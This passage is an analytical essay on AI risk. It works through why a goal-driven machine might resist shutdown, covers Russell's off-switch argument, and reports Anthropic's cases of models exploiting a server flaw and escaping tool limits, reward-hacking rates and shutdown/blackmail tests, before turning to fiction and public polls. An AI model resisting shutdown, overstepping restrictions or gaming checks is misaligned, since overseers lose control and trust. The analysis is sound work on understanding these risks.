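Both machines resist being switched off, so resistance alone is no evidence of malice. They differ in how they resist and what they do afterwards. The malicious machine attacks all five people and gives up 100 units to do it. If harming each person were worth only 10 units to it, it would still overpower the technician (910 against 900) but leave the others alone, because attacking them too would lower its score to 850. It would attack the others only if harming each person were worth more than 25 units.

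The indifferent machine never attacks the other four, because they have no bearing on its output. The technician is less safe. The machine can deal with the switch by rewiring or by overpowering the technician, and both yield 900, so it has no reason to prefer the peaceful option. If rewiring took two days instead of one, it would yield only 800, and the machine would overpower the technician to gain one day's production.

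The obvious remedy is to make the machine count injuries as a loss. A penalty above 100 units per person makes it choose the two-day rewiring over the attack. But if the attack is the only way to stay on, the penalty has to exceed 600 units before the machine allows itself to be switched off. If the job lasts a year instead of ten days, that figure rises to 36,100, because the machine would make 36,400 units by attacking and only 300 if switched off. A safeguard that works for a short task may fail on a long one, even though nobody has changed it.

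### When accepting the switch-off wins

The same machine would sometimes let its owners switch it off. If they planned to do so at the end of day nine, resisting and complying would both yield 900 units. If they planned to do so any later, resisting would be a waste of effort.

The machine would also accept if an identical one were going to take over the next morning, provided that its goal is total output, regardless of which machine produces it. Together the two machines would make 1,000 units, which is better than 900. Bostrom expects something like this of software that can easily copy itself. Such software might have little reason to keep one particular machine running, so long as something continues to pursue the goal. If the replacement had a different goal, the original calculation would apply again.

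In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines whose goal is to satisfy human preferences. They would start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat people's behaviour as evidence about them. He and colleagues at Berkeley had already analysed how such a machine would respond to an off switch. If people reach for the switch, they probably have information the machine lacks, so it has reason to let them turn it off.

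Suppose the machine is 90 per cent sure its owners want the units. Each unit is worth +1 to the owners if they want it, and does them harm worth −1 if they don't. Owners who don't want the units order a switch-off 95 per cent of the time, and owners who do want them order it by mistake 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 such cases, owners would give 45 mistaken orders (5 per cent of 900) and 95 correct ones (95 per cent of 100). After an order, the chance that the owners want the units is therefore 45 in 140, or about 32 per cent, down from 90 per cent.

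Each unit is now worth about −0.36 on average. Switching off after 300 units scores −107, while resisting and making 900 scores −321, so the machine accepts being switched off. It would score higher still by stopping at once. It accepts because it no longer treats its own idea of the goal as final, not because it has more affection for its owners than before.

The result depends heavily on the figures. If the machine begins 99.9 per cent sure that its owners want the units, it remains 98 per cent sure after the order and resists. It also resists if it thinks its owners are so erratic that they order a switch-off by mistake half the time, because the order is then weak evidence and the machine stays 83 per cent sure. Russell's machine defers only while it is in real doubt and trusts its owners' judgement. As it learns more about what people want, it may have less reason to listen to them.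 This is a serious problem for a machine meant to become very knowledgeable, especially if some of what it has learned is wrong.

### Telling a malicious machine from an indifferent one

The example suggests how the two kinds of machine would differ in practice.

| What to look for | A malicious machine | An indifferent machine |
|---|---|---|
| Does it announce itself? | Probably, once it is safe to do so, if it wants victims to know who is hurting them | Only if this helps, for instance by making a threat believable |
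| Does it taunt people? | Often, though malice does not require it | No, unless humiliating someone has a practical use |
| Does it spare people who pose no obstacle? | No, since hurting them is part of what it wants | Yes, as long as they have nothing it can use |
| Does it stop once it is safe? | No, because safety gives it more freedom to hurt people | It stops defending itself, but may go on taking resources |
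| Does it accept a harmless route that costs the same? | No | As readily as a harmful one |

Skynet, HAL and Colossus mostly belong in the right-hand column. Colossus announces itself to the world because its threats work only if people hear them.

An indifferent machine might leave nearly everyone alone if it needed few resources. Bostrom argues that very advanced machines would seldom have such modest needs, because resources would become so easy to collect. Once a machine could build a spacecraft that copies itself, a single launch would let it reach a large part of the universe. Even a machine whose goal concerned only a small region of space could use the extra material to defend that region or to calculate how best to run it.

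A limited goal might not make it stop either. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it checks, and then checks whether that check was right. Each test is worth less than the one before, but if using resources carries no penalty and the machine has no other goal, it keeps testing and gathering resources for more tests, where a person would get bored. Its designers could penalize each test or let it stop when it is sure enough, but they would have to anticipate the problem.

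The table is more useful after a machine has won than before. While people can still switch a machine off, it has reason to appear helpful whether it is malicious, indifferent or well-meaning, so the absence of taunts is poor evidence that it is safe.

### Unwanted actions in Anthropic's tests

Present-day models can't carry out plans on anything like this scale, but some of their misconduct has the same general form. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published cases in which its Claude models did things on real websites that nobody had intended, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to escape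 the limits of a web tool.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't do a task as given. Search Engine Journal describes one case in which a model got an error from a university's public analysis tool, then exploited a weakness in the server to finish the calculation. In another, a model accessed data that a local government charges for. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, which a cautious employee would have taken back to the person who set them.

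Omohundro had predicted in his talk that an intelligent system would treat barriers as problems to solve. He was talking about a machine determined to improve itself, a far more ambitious goal than finishing a calculation. But the university's server seems to have been a barrier between the model and its task, and the model could have done everything in the account without disliking the university.

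Some cases fit the argument less well because they look more like blunders than determined pursuit of a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final step of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. Another model sent a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. An account of AI harm limited to malice and cold calculation would miss such mistakes.

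Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year. No model tried to avoid being switched off, so the cases are better evidence of harm without ill will than of the larger danger Bostrom describes.

The company's remedies fit that diagnosis. It cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and added monitoring that blocked all the reported cases in tests. It is also repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get round restrictions. If the behaviour is a habit learned in training rather than a sign of malice, different training may weaken it.

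### Objections from human psychology

*Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that fears of an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asks why a superhumanly intelligent robot would want to depose its masters or massacre bystanders. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.

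Pinker's argument is a convincing criticism of much fiction. SHODAN's wish to rule as a god looks very much like human vanity in a computer. The argument has less force against Bostrom, because Pinker's account of intelligence is nearly the orthogonality thesis. Both men agree that being clever doesn't make anyone want to dominate. Bostrom expects a struggle over control because control is useful for so many other purposes, and Pinker doesn't address that reason when he asks why a robot would want control.

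Pinker makes a second argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, from which Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* is adapted. He doubts that a system clever enough to take over the world could be foolish enough to wreck it by misunderstanding what people had asked for. This is a good objection to scenarios involving a machine like Wiener's broom, which is powerful but stupid. Language models also give it some support, since they usually interpret ambiguous wording as the person meant it.

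But understanding what someone meant is different from being guided by it. A tax adviser who finds a loophole may know exactly what Parliament intended, and that knowledge may even have helped him find the loophole. A misaligned machine could likewise understand its makers' wishes perfectly and pursue something else, because training had rewarded something else. Pinker's argument gives us reason to expect fewer simple misunderstandings from very capable machines, but not fewer failures of this other kind.

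In September 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave a biological version of the objection in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured those that had it. Among our own ancestors, who were often violent primates, intelligence also helped individuals to dominate others, so people tend to conflate intelligence with dominance. AI systems have no such history. Zador and LeCun write that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do.

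Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight one another for mates. Orangutans live largely alone, and only the males fight for mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the desire to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the most intelligent.

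Even if all this is true, the chess robot, like Bostrom's sand-counting machine, would still have a reason to stay switched on. Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal", and the arithmetic with 300 and 900 requires only a goal that takes time to reach. They have shown that a machine need not have a survival instinct, but not that it would never resist being switched off.

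In the online argument that followed the article, Russell replied to LeCun by describing a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off, and a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, and that plan requires no instinct or emotion. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

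LeCun and Russell mainly disagree about how hard it is to design the safeguards. LeCun treats this as ordinary engineering, like making cars and aircraft safe. Russell thinks that people are bad at writing down everything they care about, and that a capable machine will exploit whatever they leave out. The worked example slightly supports Russell, because the right penalty for injuries depended on how long the machine had to run. But the example is simplified, and engineers can usually test their safeguards and try again, though they would have fewer chances with a machine that could resist correction.

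### Are real systems single-minded?

Another objection is that the argument describes a machine nobody has built. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) points out that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the positions it searches. Being unplugged isn't one of those positions. Chess programs have been far better than any human player for decades, and none has tried to stop its owner from shutting it down.

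This is right about chess programs and was a fair reply to Omohundro's example. But he had in mind a system that pursues its goal by acting in the world, where it can learn that it can be unplugged. Language models that work as agents are closer to that kind of system. They read web pages, run programs and fill in forms, so their options can include tampering with whatever restricts them.

Omohundro also argued that machines would become more single-minded over time. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste petrol, and a clever opponent could make money from these circular preferences. A machine able to improve itself would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a single score. Bostrom is more cautious, at least about inconsistent beliefs. A system that never encounters anyone who would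 exploit them loses little by keeping them, and correcting them takes effort.

Today's models are not perfectly consistent. They respond differently to small changes in wording, and their training encourages them to finish the task but also to obey rules and admit failure, so the single total in the worked example describes them poorly. Such a model could easily stop on day three because someone asked it to.

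It could also pursue a single task too hard on one occasion, which is roughly what happened in the October cases. The safety company Gray Swan measures a related fault called reward hacking, in which a model passes the check on a task without doing the task. A model may learn to do this if its training rewards it only for passing the check. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in the company's 25 test scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Models from several other developers had rates in double figures.

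These differences suggest that narrow pursuit of a reward is a matter of degree, and that developers can reduce it. That counts against the claim that every capable system must end up behaving like Omohundro's chess robot. Even the low rates add up, though, because agents have many chances to cheat each day. At 0.8 per cent, a model would cheat about once in 125 opportunities, and at 4.1 per cent, about once in 24.

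Tests of self-preservation are harder to interpret, because the researchers often tell the model to put one goal above everything else. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) examines a test that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had cited as a sign that chatbots "want to survive like we do". The researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email with the news that it would be shut down because the company had abandoned that aim, and with details of how it might copy itself to another server. A similar doubt applies to the better-known experiments in which Anthropic found that models resorted to blackmail.

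When the magazine asked Hinton whether the model had a survival instinct, he appealed to instrumental convergence, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will see that it needs to survive. The test is compatible with that, but it can't show that a chatbot would reason this way without such a heavy hint. It does show that an instruction can make a model behave much more like the machine in the worked example than it otherwise would. Outside a laboratory, an impatient manager might casually tell a system to do something at all costs.

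## Whether fiction is a fair guide to AI risk

Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee-fetching robot are as imaginary as Skynet. Anyone who says that *The Terminator* proves nothing about real AI therefore has to explain why a researcher's imaginary robot should be better evidence.

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against using stories as evidence about AI. He complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people replied with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called their mistake generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as if they were real observations.

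### The case against learning from stories

Writers choose events that will hold an audience. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who asked in 2002 when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom thought this might be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. The disasters in films are therefore a biased sample of the possible ones.

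Correcting for that bias would not be enough, in Yudkowsky's view, because a storyteller has to settle on one course of events. A forecaster can give the stock market a 60 per cent chance of rising, but a novelist has to make it rise or fall. Yudkowsky parodies a story told in probabilities, in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft with a titanium sword (30 per cent), an iron crowbar (20 per cent) or a black discus from Stonehenge (45 per cent). A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's own essays seldom contain probabilities either. An essayist can still write "I don't know", though, which a narrator can't do about what the hero is holding.

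Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Suppose a plot needs ten developments, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten will happen is only about 11 per cent, and with twenty such developments it is about 1 per cent.

People tend to overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people chose between two bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which nine-tenths were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although it wins 48 per cent of the time and the first wins 50 per cent.

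The same people also undervalued a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was one-tenth red, though the bet wins 52 per cent of the time. This second mistake may matter as much for AI. If a disaster could happen in many ways, each unlikely, someone with one film in mind might overrate the disaster it shows and still underrate the overall danger.

Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion from a film, because doing so skips most of the work, which is finding a possibility that deserves attention. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities that remain, so it takes about 20 bits to pick out one in a million, and the first 18 narrow the field to about four. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will keep people in pods, as in *The Matrix*, has picked out a possibility without doing that narrowing. Starting from the film also steers the conversation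 towards armies and who would win, and away from what kinds of mind people could build or what they could do beforehand.

He thinks *Terminator* fans treat Skynet's war as if it had happened on another planet much like Earth, and cite it as a precedent. He does not claim that audiences believe what they see, since fans didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the war.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was making excuses for a fictional character.

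### From a wheel of fortune to a film

Yudkowsky argues that a story can affect people's judgement even when they know it is invented, because irrelevant information can shift their estimates. His essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* recounts the classic experiment on this effect.

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number from 0 to 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that got 10 and 45 per cent in the group that got 65. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce it.

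Absurd numbers can influence people's estimates as much as sensible ones. Yudkowsky cites a study by Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler in which people estimated when Einstein first visited the United States. The years 1215 and 1992 shifted their answers as much as 1905 and 1939 did. This result is the closest to the effect he attributes to fiction, because 1215 influenced people even though hardly anyone could have believed it was the right date.

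Warnings don't help much either. In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996), 408 students estimated how many doctors were in the local phone book. Most first saw a high number, and most of those also got a warning about its influence. Every group that saw the number guessed higher than the group that didn't, regardless of the warning's content or timing. Even the students who said the number had no effect on them guessed 365 on average, compared with 219 for those who never saw it.

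But Tversky and Kahneman made people compare the number on the wheel with the right answer before they gave an estimate, and nobody makes cinema audiences do that. Wilson and colleagues found that a number could sometimes influence people without the comparison, but only if they paid it enough attention. Students who copied out five pages of numbers, supposedly for a study of handwriting, showed an effect when they answered a question about cancer in what looked like a separate survey, but those who copied only one page did not. In another of the experiments, people who knew a lot about the subject were unaffected.

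Later researchers have had trouble finding any effect from numbers that people merely come across. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, tested the idea that people will pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. They found no significant effect in three studies, although the two-step procedure worked as usual. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a second failure, by the large project Many Labs 2, which measured an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 in the original study.

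*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 results, finds a large overall effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. The effect shrinks or disappears when people only happen to see the anchor number, or when that number measures a different kind of thing from the answer. Both conditions usually hold for films, which people watch years before anyone asks them about AI and remember as plots rather than numbers.

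The anchoring research therefore gives little support to the idea that merely having seen *The Terminator* distorts someone's later judgement. It better fits Yudkowsky's complaint about journalists, who ask him whether the future will be like *2001* or like the film *A.I.* Their question starts with a comparison, as Tversky and Kahneman's did. An answer to it could easily stay too close to the films, though no one has shown this in an experiment like Tversky and Kahneman's.

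Another finding in the 1974 paper seems more relevant to fiction. People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can imagine it. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of two could be formed from ten people, and how many committees of eight. The median guesses were 70 and 20. Both answers are 45, because each choice of two people leaves out a different group of eight. People guessed higher for committees of two because small committees are easier to picture.

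They apply this to the risks of an expedition. A vivid list of mishaps can make it seem terribly dangerous, while people may overlook a danger that nobody has thought of. A film about killer robots could in principle have both effects, making one danger easy to picture and leaving the rest obscure. Only studies of audiences can show whether films do this.

### What stories can contribute

Yudkowsky himself has used fiction to show how an AI disaster might happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the middle section of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, tells a specific science-fiction story about such a disaster, with the caveat that it is only an example.

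Wei Dai defends this sort of use in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*. Dai agrees that fiction provides little evidence but thinks it can provide insight, for instance by suggesting a possibility that a reader had never considered and ought to take seriously. This helps ordinary people because, unlike a perfect reasoner, they haven't already thought of every possibility. The T-1000, the shape-shifting killer in *Terminator 2*, gave one of Dai's readers an early idea of a machine that pursues its goal efficiently, and the reader thinks this later made it easier to imagine a mind unlike a human one.

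Another reader objected that in a sane world people would get such ideas by asking what could happen, not what would make an entertaining story. The reader saw this as the difference between the Terminator and the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

This comes close to explaining why the chess robot should count for more than Skynet's defeat. In a thought experiment, the conclusion is supposed to follow from the assumptions, and anyone can check whether it does by changing the details. If Russell's robot fetches tea instead of coffee, it still can't fetch anything when it is off. In a story, the author decides what happens, so a scene in which a woman prays and then wins the lottery is no evidence that prayer works, even though people do pray and do win lotteries.

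A film can contain both plot choices and reasoning that can be checked outside the story. In the Terminator films, the survivors beat Skynet because the film-makers wanted them to, and a different script could have had them lose. But Skynet also has a reason to strike when its operators try to shut it down, and viewers can judge whether that reasoning is sound independently of the film.

AISafety.info, a site for newcomers to the subject, recommends treating stories as "illustrations rather than arguments". One of its examples is Asimov's "Liar!", in which a robot that must not harm people will hurt someone whether it tells the truth or conceals it. The story gives readers an idea of how a reasonable-sounding rule might fail, but it can't establish that rules for real machines will.

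Reading more fiction may also help, because someone who has read about many different futures is less likely to mistake one of them for a forecast. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, someone pointed out that people who read no science fiction tend to imagine the future as the present with jetpacks, rather than approach it with an open mind, because they have never encountered any other version.

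The political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, defends using fiction to think about AI risk because people have little else to go on. History offers plenty of plagues but hardly any cases of a new technology threatening to end the world. The best real comparison Drezner had seen was with laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. Experts therefore turn to fiction, as everyone else does, and he is surprised only that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often. When the investor Ian Hogarth warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to build "God-like AI", he referred to *Jurassic Park*.

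Drezner explains that people use fiction because there are few real precedents, but that shortage doesn't make the fiction accurate. A famous film can still be useful because it is widely known, so a speaker can use it to explain how the real danger differs. People who avoid films usually make some other comparison. *Against most AI risk analogies* lists several from writers on AI, who have likened it to an engineered virus, a corporation and something summoned through a portal.

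### The dispute over *The Terminator*

In March 2021, Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked his guest Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, whether that sort of thing was for real. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like *Terminator*, and suggested comparing it to the cigarette company Philip Morris. She said that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come with guns had damaged work on AI risk, because anyone who had them in mind would find the problem ridiculous.

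Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster, had made a similar complaint in a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, calling the idea of spontaneously malicious robots a straw man. Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject.

In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger skluug quotes both conversations and argues that Piper should have said yes. Skluug says the critics object to a motive that isn't in the films, and suspects they are thinking of *The Matrix*. Skynet attacks people because they threaten it, which makes it an example of instrumental convergence. Skluug argues that the case for worrying about AI needs only two claims, both of which are in *The Terminator*: that AI may become more powerful than people, and that it may not share their goals.

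This is right as an account of Skynet's motive. It also gets some support from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He had described two ways AI might lead to catastrophe, which Vox covered under a headline saying that AI disaster "won't look like the Terminator". In the second, AI systems seek influence, which Vox took to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied, in a comment that skluug quotes, that he had meant control of resources in general, including the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

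skluug also thinks that denying the likeness backfires. If a speaker says that the danger is nothing like the film and then describes machines wiping out humanity, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. People find the film's plot silly largely because a computer tries to exterminate everyone, and that is the part that the speaker can't leave out.

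A month later, Yglesias (2022), in *The case for Terminator analogies*, agreed with skluug, provided people compare AI to Skynet and not to the armed robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger. He also likes the films' politics. In the second film, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research behind Skynet, but the third shows that she only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is realistic, because rival armed forces will not all stop developing AI, and concludes that someone has to work out how to build it safely.

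He also thinks it is to the films' credit that they annoy AI researchers who see no danger. This is a weak argument, since a bad comparison would annoy them too. He makes a better point about Asimov, which is that a hit film featuring the Three Laws of Robotics would be a chance to explain why they wouldn't work. A robot that strictly obeyed the rule against letting people come to harm would have to interfere in everything they did, and one that obeyed it loosely would need human common sense to know when to apply it.

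skluug's readers had a stronger objection than the one about hatred, which was that the films are mostly about fighting androids. One of them, MakoYass, reckoned that they spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes of lip service to it. Another, Andre, worried that viewers would think they could make AI safe by not building robot soldiers. In a follow-up, skluug conceded that someone who hears "yes, like Terminator" will probably picture a robot trampling on skulls, when it would be better to picture researchers working on a technical problem. But a listener who hears "no" may picture nothing at all. skluug also found Philip Morris a poor substitute. A cigarette company can kill its customers without hating them, but it isn't going to exterminate humanity.

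In the follow-up, skluug also retracted the accusation that it was "fundamentally dishonest" to reject the comparison for fear of sounding crazy. A reader named Mauricio had replied that busy engineers and officials decide quickly which ideas deserve a hearing, and may ignore one that looks silly. skluug agreed that the accusation had been too idealistic, since whether one thing is like another is largely a matter of opinion. Another reader, Anson Ho, noted that AI might cause a catastrophe nothing like the film's, for example through mass surveillance. skluug accepted that the original post should have said it was only about misaligned systems that could wipe out humanity.

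Aryeh Englander, who often explains AI risk to people, had found the comparison helpful because listeners easily separated the time travel and androids from the main concern, and the film made the danger feel real to them. Englander had repeated the usual complaints about Skynet before seeing *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed to discover how close the film came to the researchers' worry. Mauricio and Englander were probably thinking of different listeners, and both relied only on personal impressions. Another commenter sensibly proposed testing the messages on real audiences.

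Much of the disagreement comes from judging the film as a whole. Skynet's motive is close to what many researchers fear, but the war that follows is not. A yes or no can't convey that, so the best reply is probably a longer one like Yglesias's, which accepts Skynet as a fair comparison but not the androids.

### What the malicious image might cost

Critics of the comparison mostly worry that people who expect a hateful machine will prepare badly for an indifferent one. Most often, the worry is that these people will dismiss the whole danger as silly. In *Domination*, Butterick quotes a US congressman who defended light regulation by saying that the harms of AI "do not include an army of evil robots". Butterick agrees that such an army is outlandish, because a machine trying to fight people would find cheaper methods than building humanoid soldiers.

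That is a reason to doubt the soldiers, but it does not show that AI could never take control by other means. Logic is enough to show that this inference is a mistake, but it takes evidence to show that films cause people to make it. One congressman is not much evidence, since he may have wanted light regulation anyway and found robots easy to mock. One of Yudkowsky's commenters had a more direct experience. When the commenter gave a talk about self-replicating killing machines in space, a subject familiar from Fred Saberhagen's novels, some listeners didn't take it seriously, though they might worry about more ordinary threats to humanity.

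People who expect dangerous machines to be hateful might also assume that a warm and patient one is safe. Friendliness is weak evidence of safety, because any machine that people can still switch off has reason to be pleasant. Even if people do trust polite chatbots too much, films may not be the cause, since most of us are inclined to trust polite humans too.

People may also watch for the wrong warning signs. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet becomes self-aware shortly before it attacks, so a viewer might expect trouble to begin when a computer wakes up or starts to hate. Russell's coffee robot would do neither. Apparent hatred could also cause false alarms, because a chatbot will write a furious speech against humanity if someone asks for one. A better sign is what a system does when something blocks its task. People could see that the conduct of Anthropic's models in the October cases was a problem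 without finding hatred or consciousness in them. Hatred and consciousness would therefore be poor signs to rely on, but this argument doesn't establish how many people rely on them.

Finally, the films may lead people to expect a fair fight. skluug admits that *The Terminator* is misleading here, and points out that there would be no film if the humans had no chance. The reader who learned from the T-1000 noted that a real one would have killed its target as soon as it had a clear shot, and that Skynet could have sent a nuclear bomb instead. Someone who expects a long war might assume there will be time to respond after the first attack.

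Expecting people to defeat a hostile AI could be a fatal mistake against the kind of superintelligence that Yudkowsky fears, but people might well defeat a weaker system. Whether they can win has little to do with malice, since AM, the computer in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", hates its victims and gives them almost no chance.

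## What people believe an AI would want

Someone who tells a pollster that AI could end humanity may not expect a machine like AM, which hurts people because it wants to. One person might fear that terrorists will use a chatbot to design a virus, in which case any malice is the terrorists'. Another might expect software to run the power grid without supervision and crash it by mistake. A third might think her own chatbot is lonely and harmless.

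Surveys often fail to separate four beliefs: that AI could cause a catastrophe, that it would act on its own, that it has feelings or consciousness, and that it would intend to harm people. Pollsters have measured the first many times, but they seem to ask about the fourth less than any of the others.

### A British survey from 2019

After finding four hopes and four matching fears in 300 works about AI, Cave and Dihal surveyed the British public about them. They worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC and summarized each hope or fear in one sentence. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports the answers of 1,078 people from an online panel, weighted to match the UK population. People rated each sentence from 1 to 10 for how concerned or excited it made them, and again for how likely they thought it was. The percentages below count only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

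| Researchers' label | What the sentence said | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising | AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Dominance | AI might strengthen our military power with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Obsolescence | We might rely on machines too much and no longer need people for jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
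| Ease | AI might make daily life easier by doing more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |

The sentence labelled "uprising" describes computers becoming more powerful than people, not a revolt. Such a computer could be a tyrant, a wise ruler or something that ignores people, and 7 per cent found the idea exciting. The label "dominance" is also easy to misread, because it refers to human armies with better weapons. More people thought this likely than thought computers would overtake us, but fewer worried about it.

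The researchers also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Another 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Only 14 mentioned fiction, though nobody had asked them where their ideas came from. The film *A.I.* came up most often, with six mentions, and *The Terminator* came up twice.

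Cave and colleagues worry that people who picture AI as a robot will think about killer robots and overlook problems such as biased algorithms. That could happen, but "robot" can also mean a harmless machine such as a vacuum cleaner, so the word alone is poor evidence that someone expects an attack.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, put the same question to 330 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex, ethnicity and politics. When they grouped the answers by similarity, the largest group, 132 people, described a system that finds patterns in data and makes predictions. Another 81 described a human-like companion, 76 something that would disrupt jobs and society, and 41 an assistant that saves time. Many of these Americans described something close to the AI they could already use, but the country and the method were different,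 so this can't show that people have stopped thinking of robots.

### How many people expect a catastrophe

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in the United States. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two.

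It seems strange to expect the end of humanity and worry more about other things. Some of these voters may feel they can do nothing about it. In the 2019 British survey, 62 per cent of people disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Other voters may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered.

Pollsters often ask about concern, which is different from expectation. A homeowner can be concerned about fire and still think one unlikely. YouGov (2025) found that more Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI "causing the end of the human race" than had been in March of that year.

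YouGov had earlier checked whether its wording exaggerated this concern. The first version of its question assumed that AI could end humanity, and it followed a question about pausing AI development that mentioned profound risks. YouGov corrected both faults and got almost the same result. About 46 per cent of American adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned that AI could end humanity, and 10 per cent thought it impossible. But AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

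Asking people whether they agree with a statement can produce a higher figure than asking what they think is likely. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, cite a representative American survey from 2023 in which 48 per cent agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction. Jain reported 27 per cent in 2026, but the samples and questions were different, so the two figures don't show that the fear declined.

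People's answers can also seem to contradict each other. YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo in October 2025, and Android Central (2025) reported in its headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. Yet 61 per cent of the same sample thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right about the majority, more than a tenth of the sample must have held both views. These people may have been judging separate possible futures, or they may think that a machine no cleverer than a person could still help start a nuclear war.

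Far fewer people mention AI when nobody suggests it to them. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,452 British adults. It asked them to list the three things most likely to lead to "the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". After weighting the answers, it estimated that 9 per cent of the public would name AI. Climate change came first with 58 per cent, ahead of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42 per cent), pandemics (37 per cent), and asteroids and other cosmic events (25 per cent).

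In 2023, YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes and let them choose up to three, and about 17 per cent chose robots or AI. The difference is more striking than it looks, because people chose only about two causes from YouGov's list, whereas most people in the later survey wrote down three, which gave AI more chances to appear.

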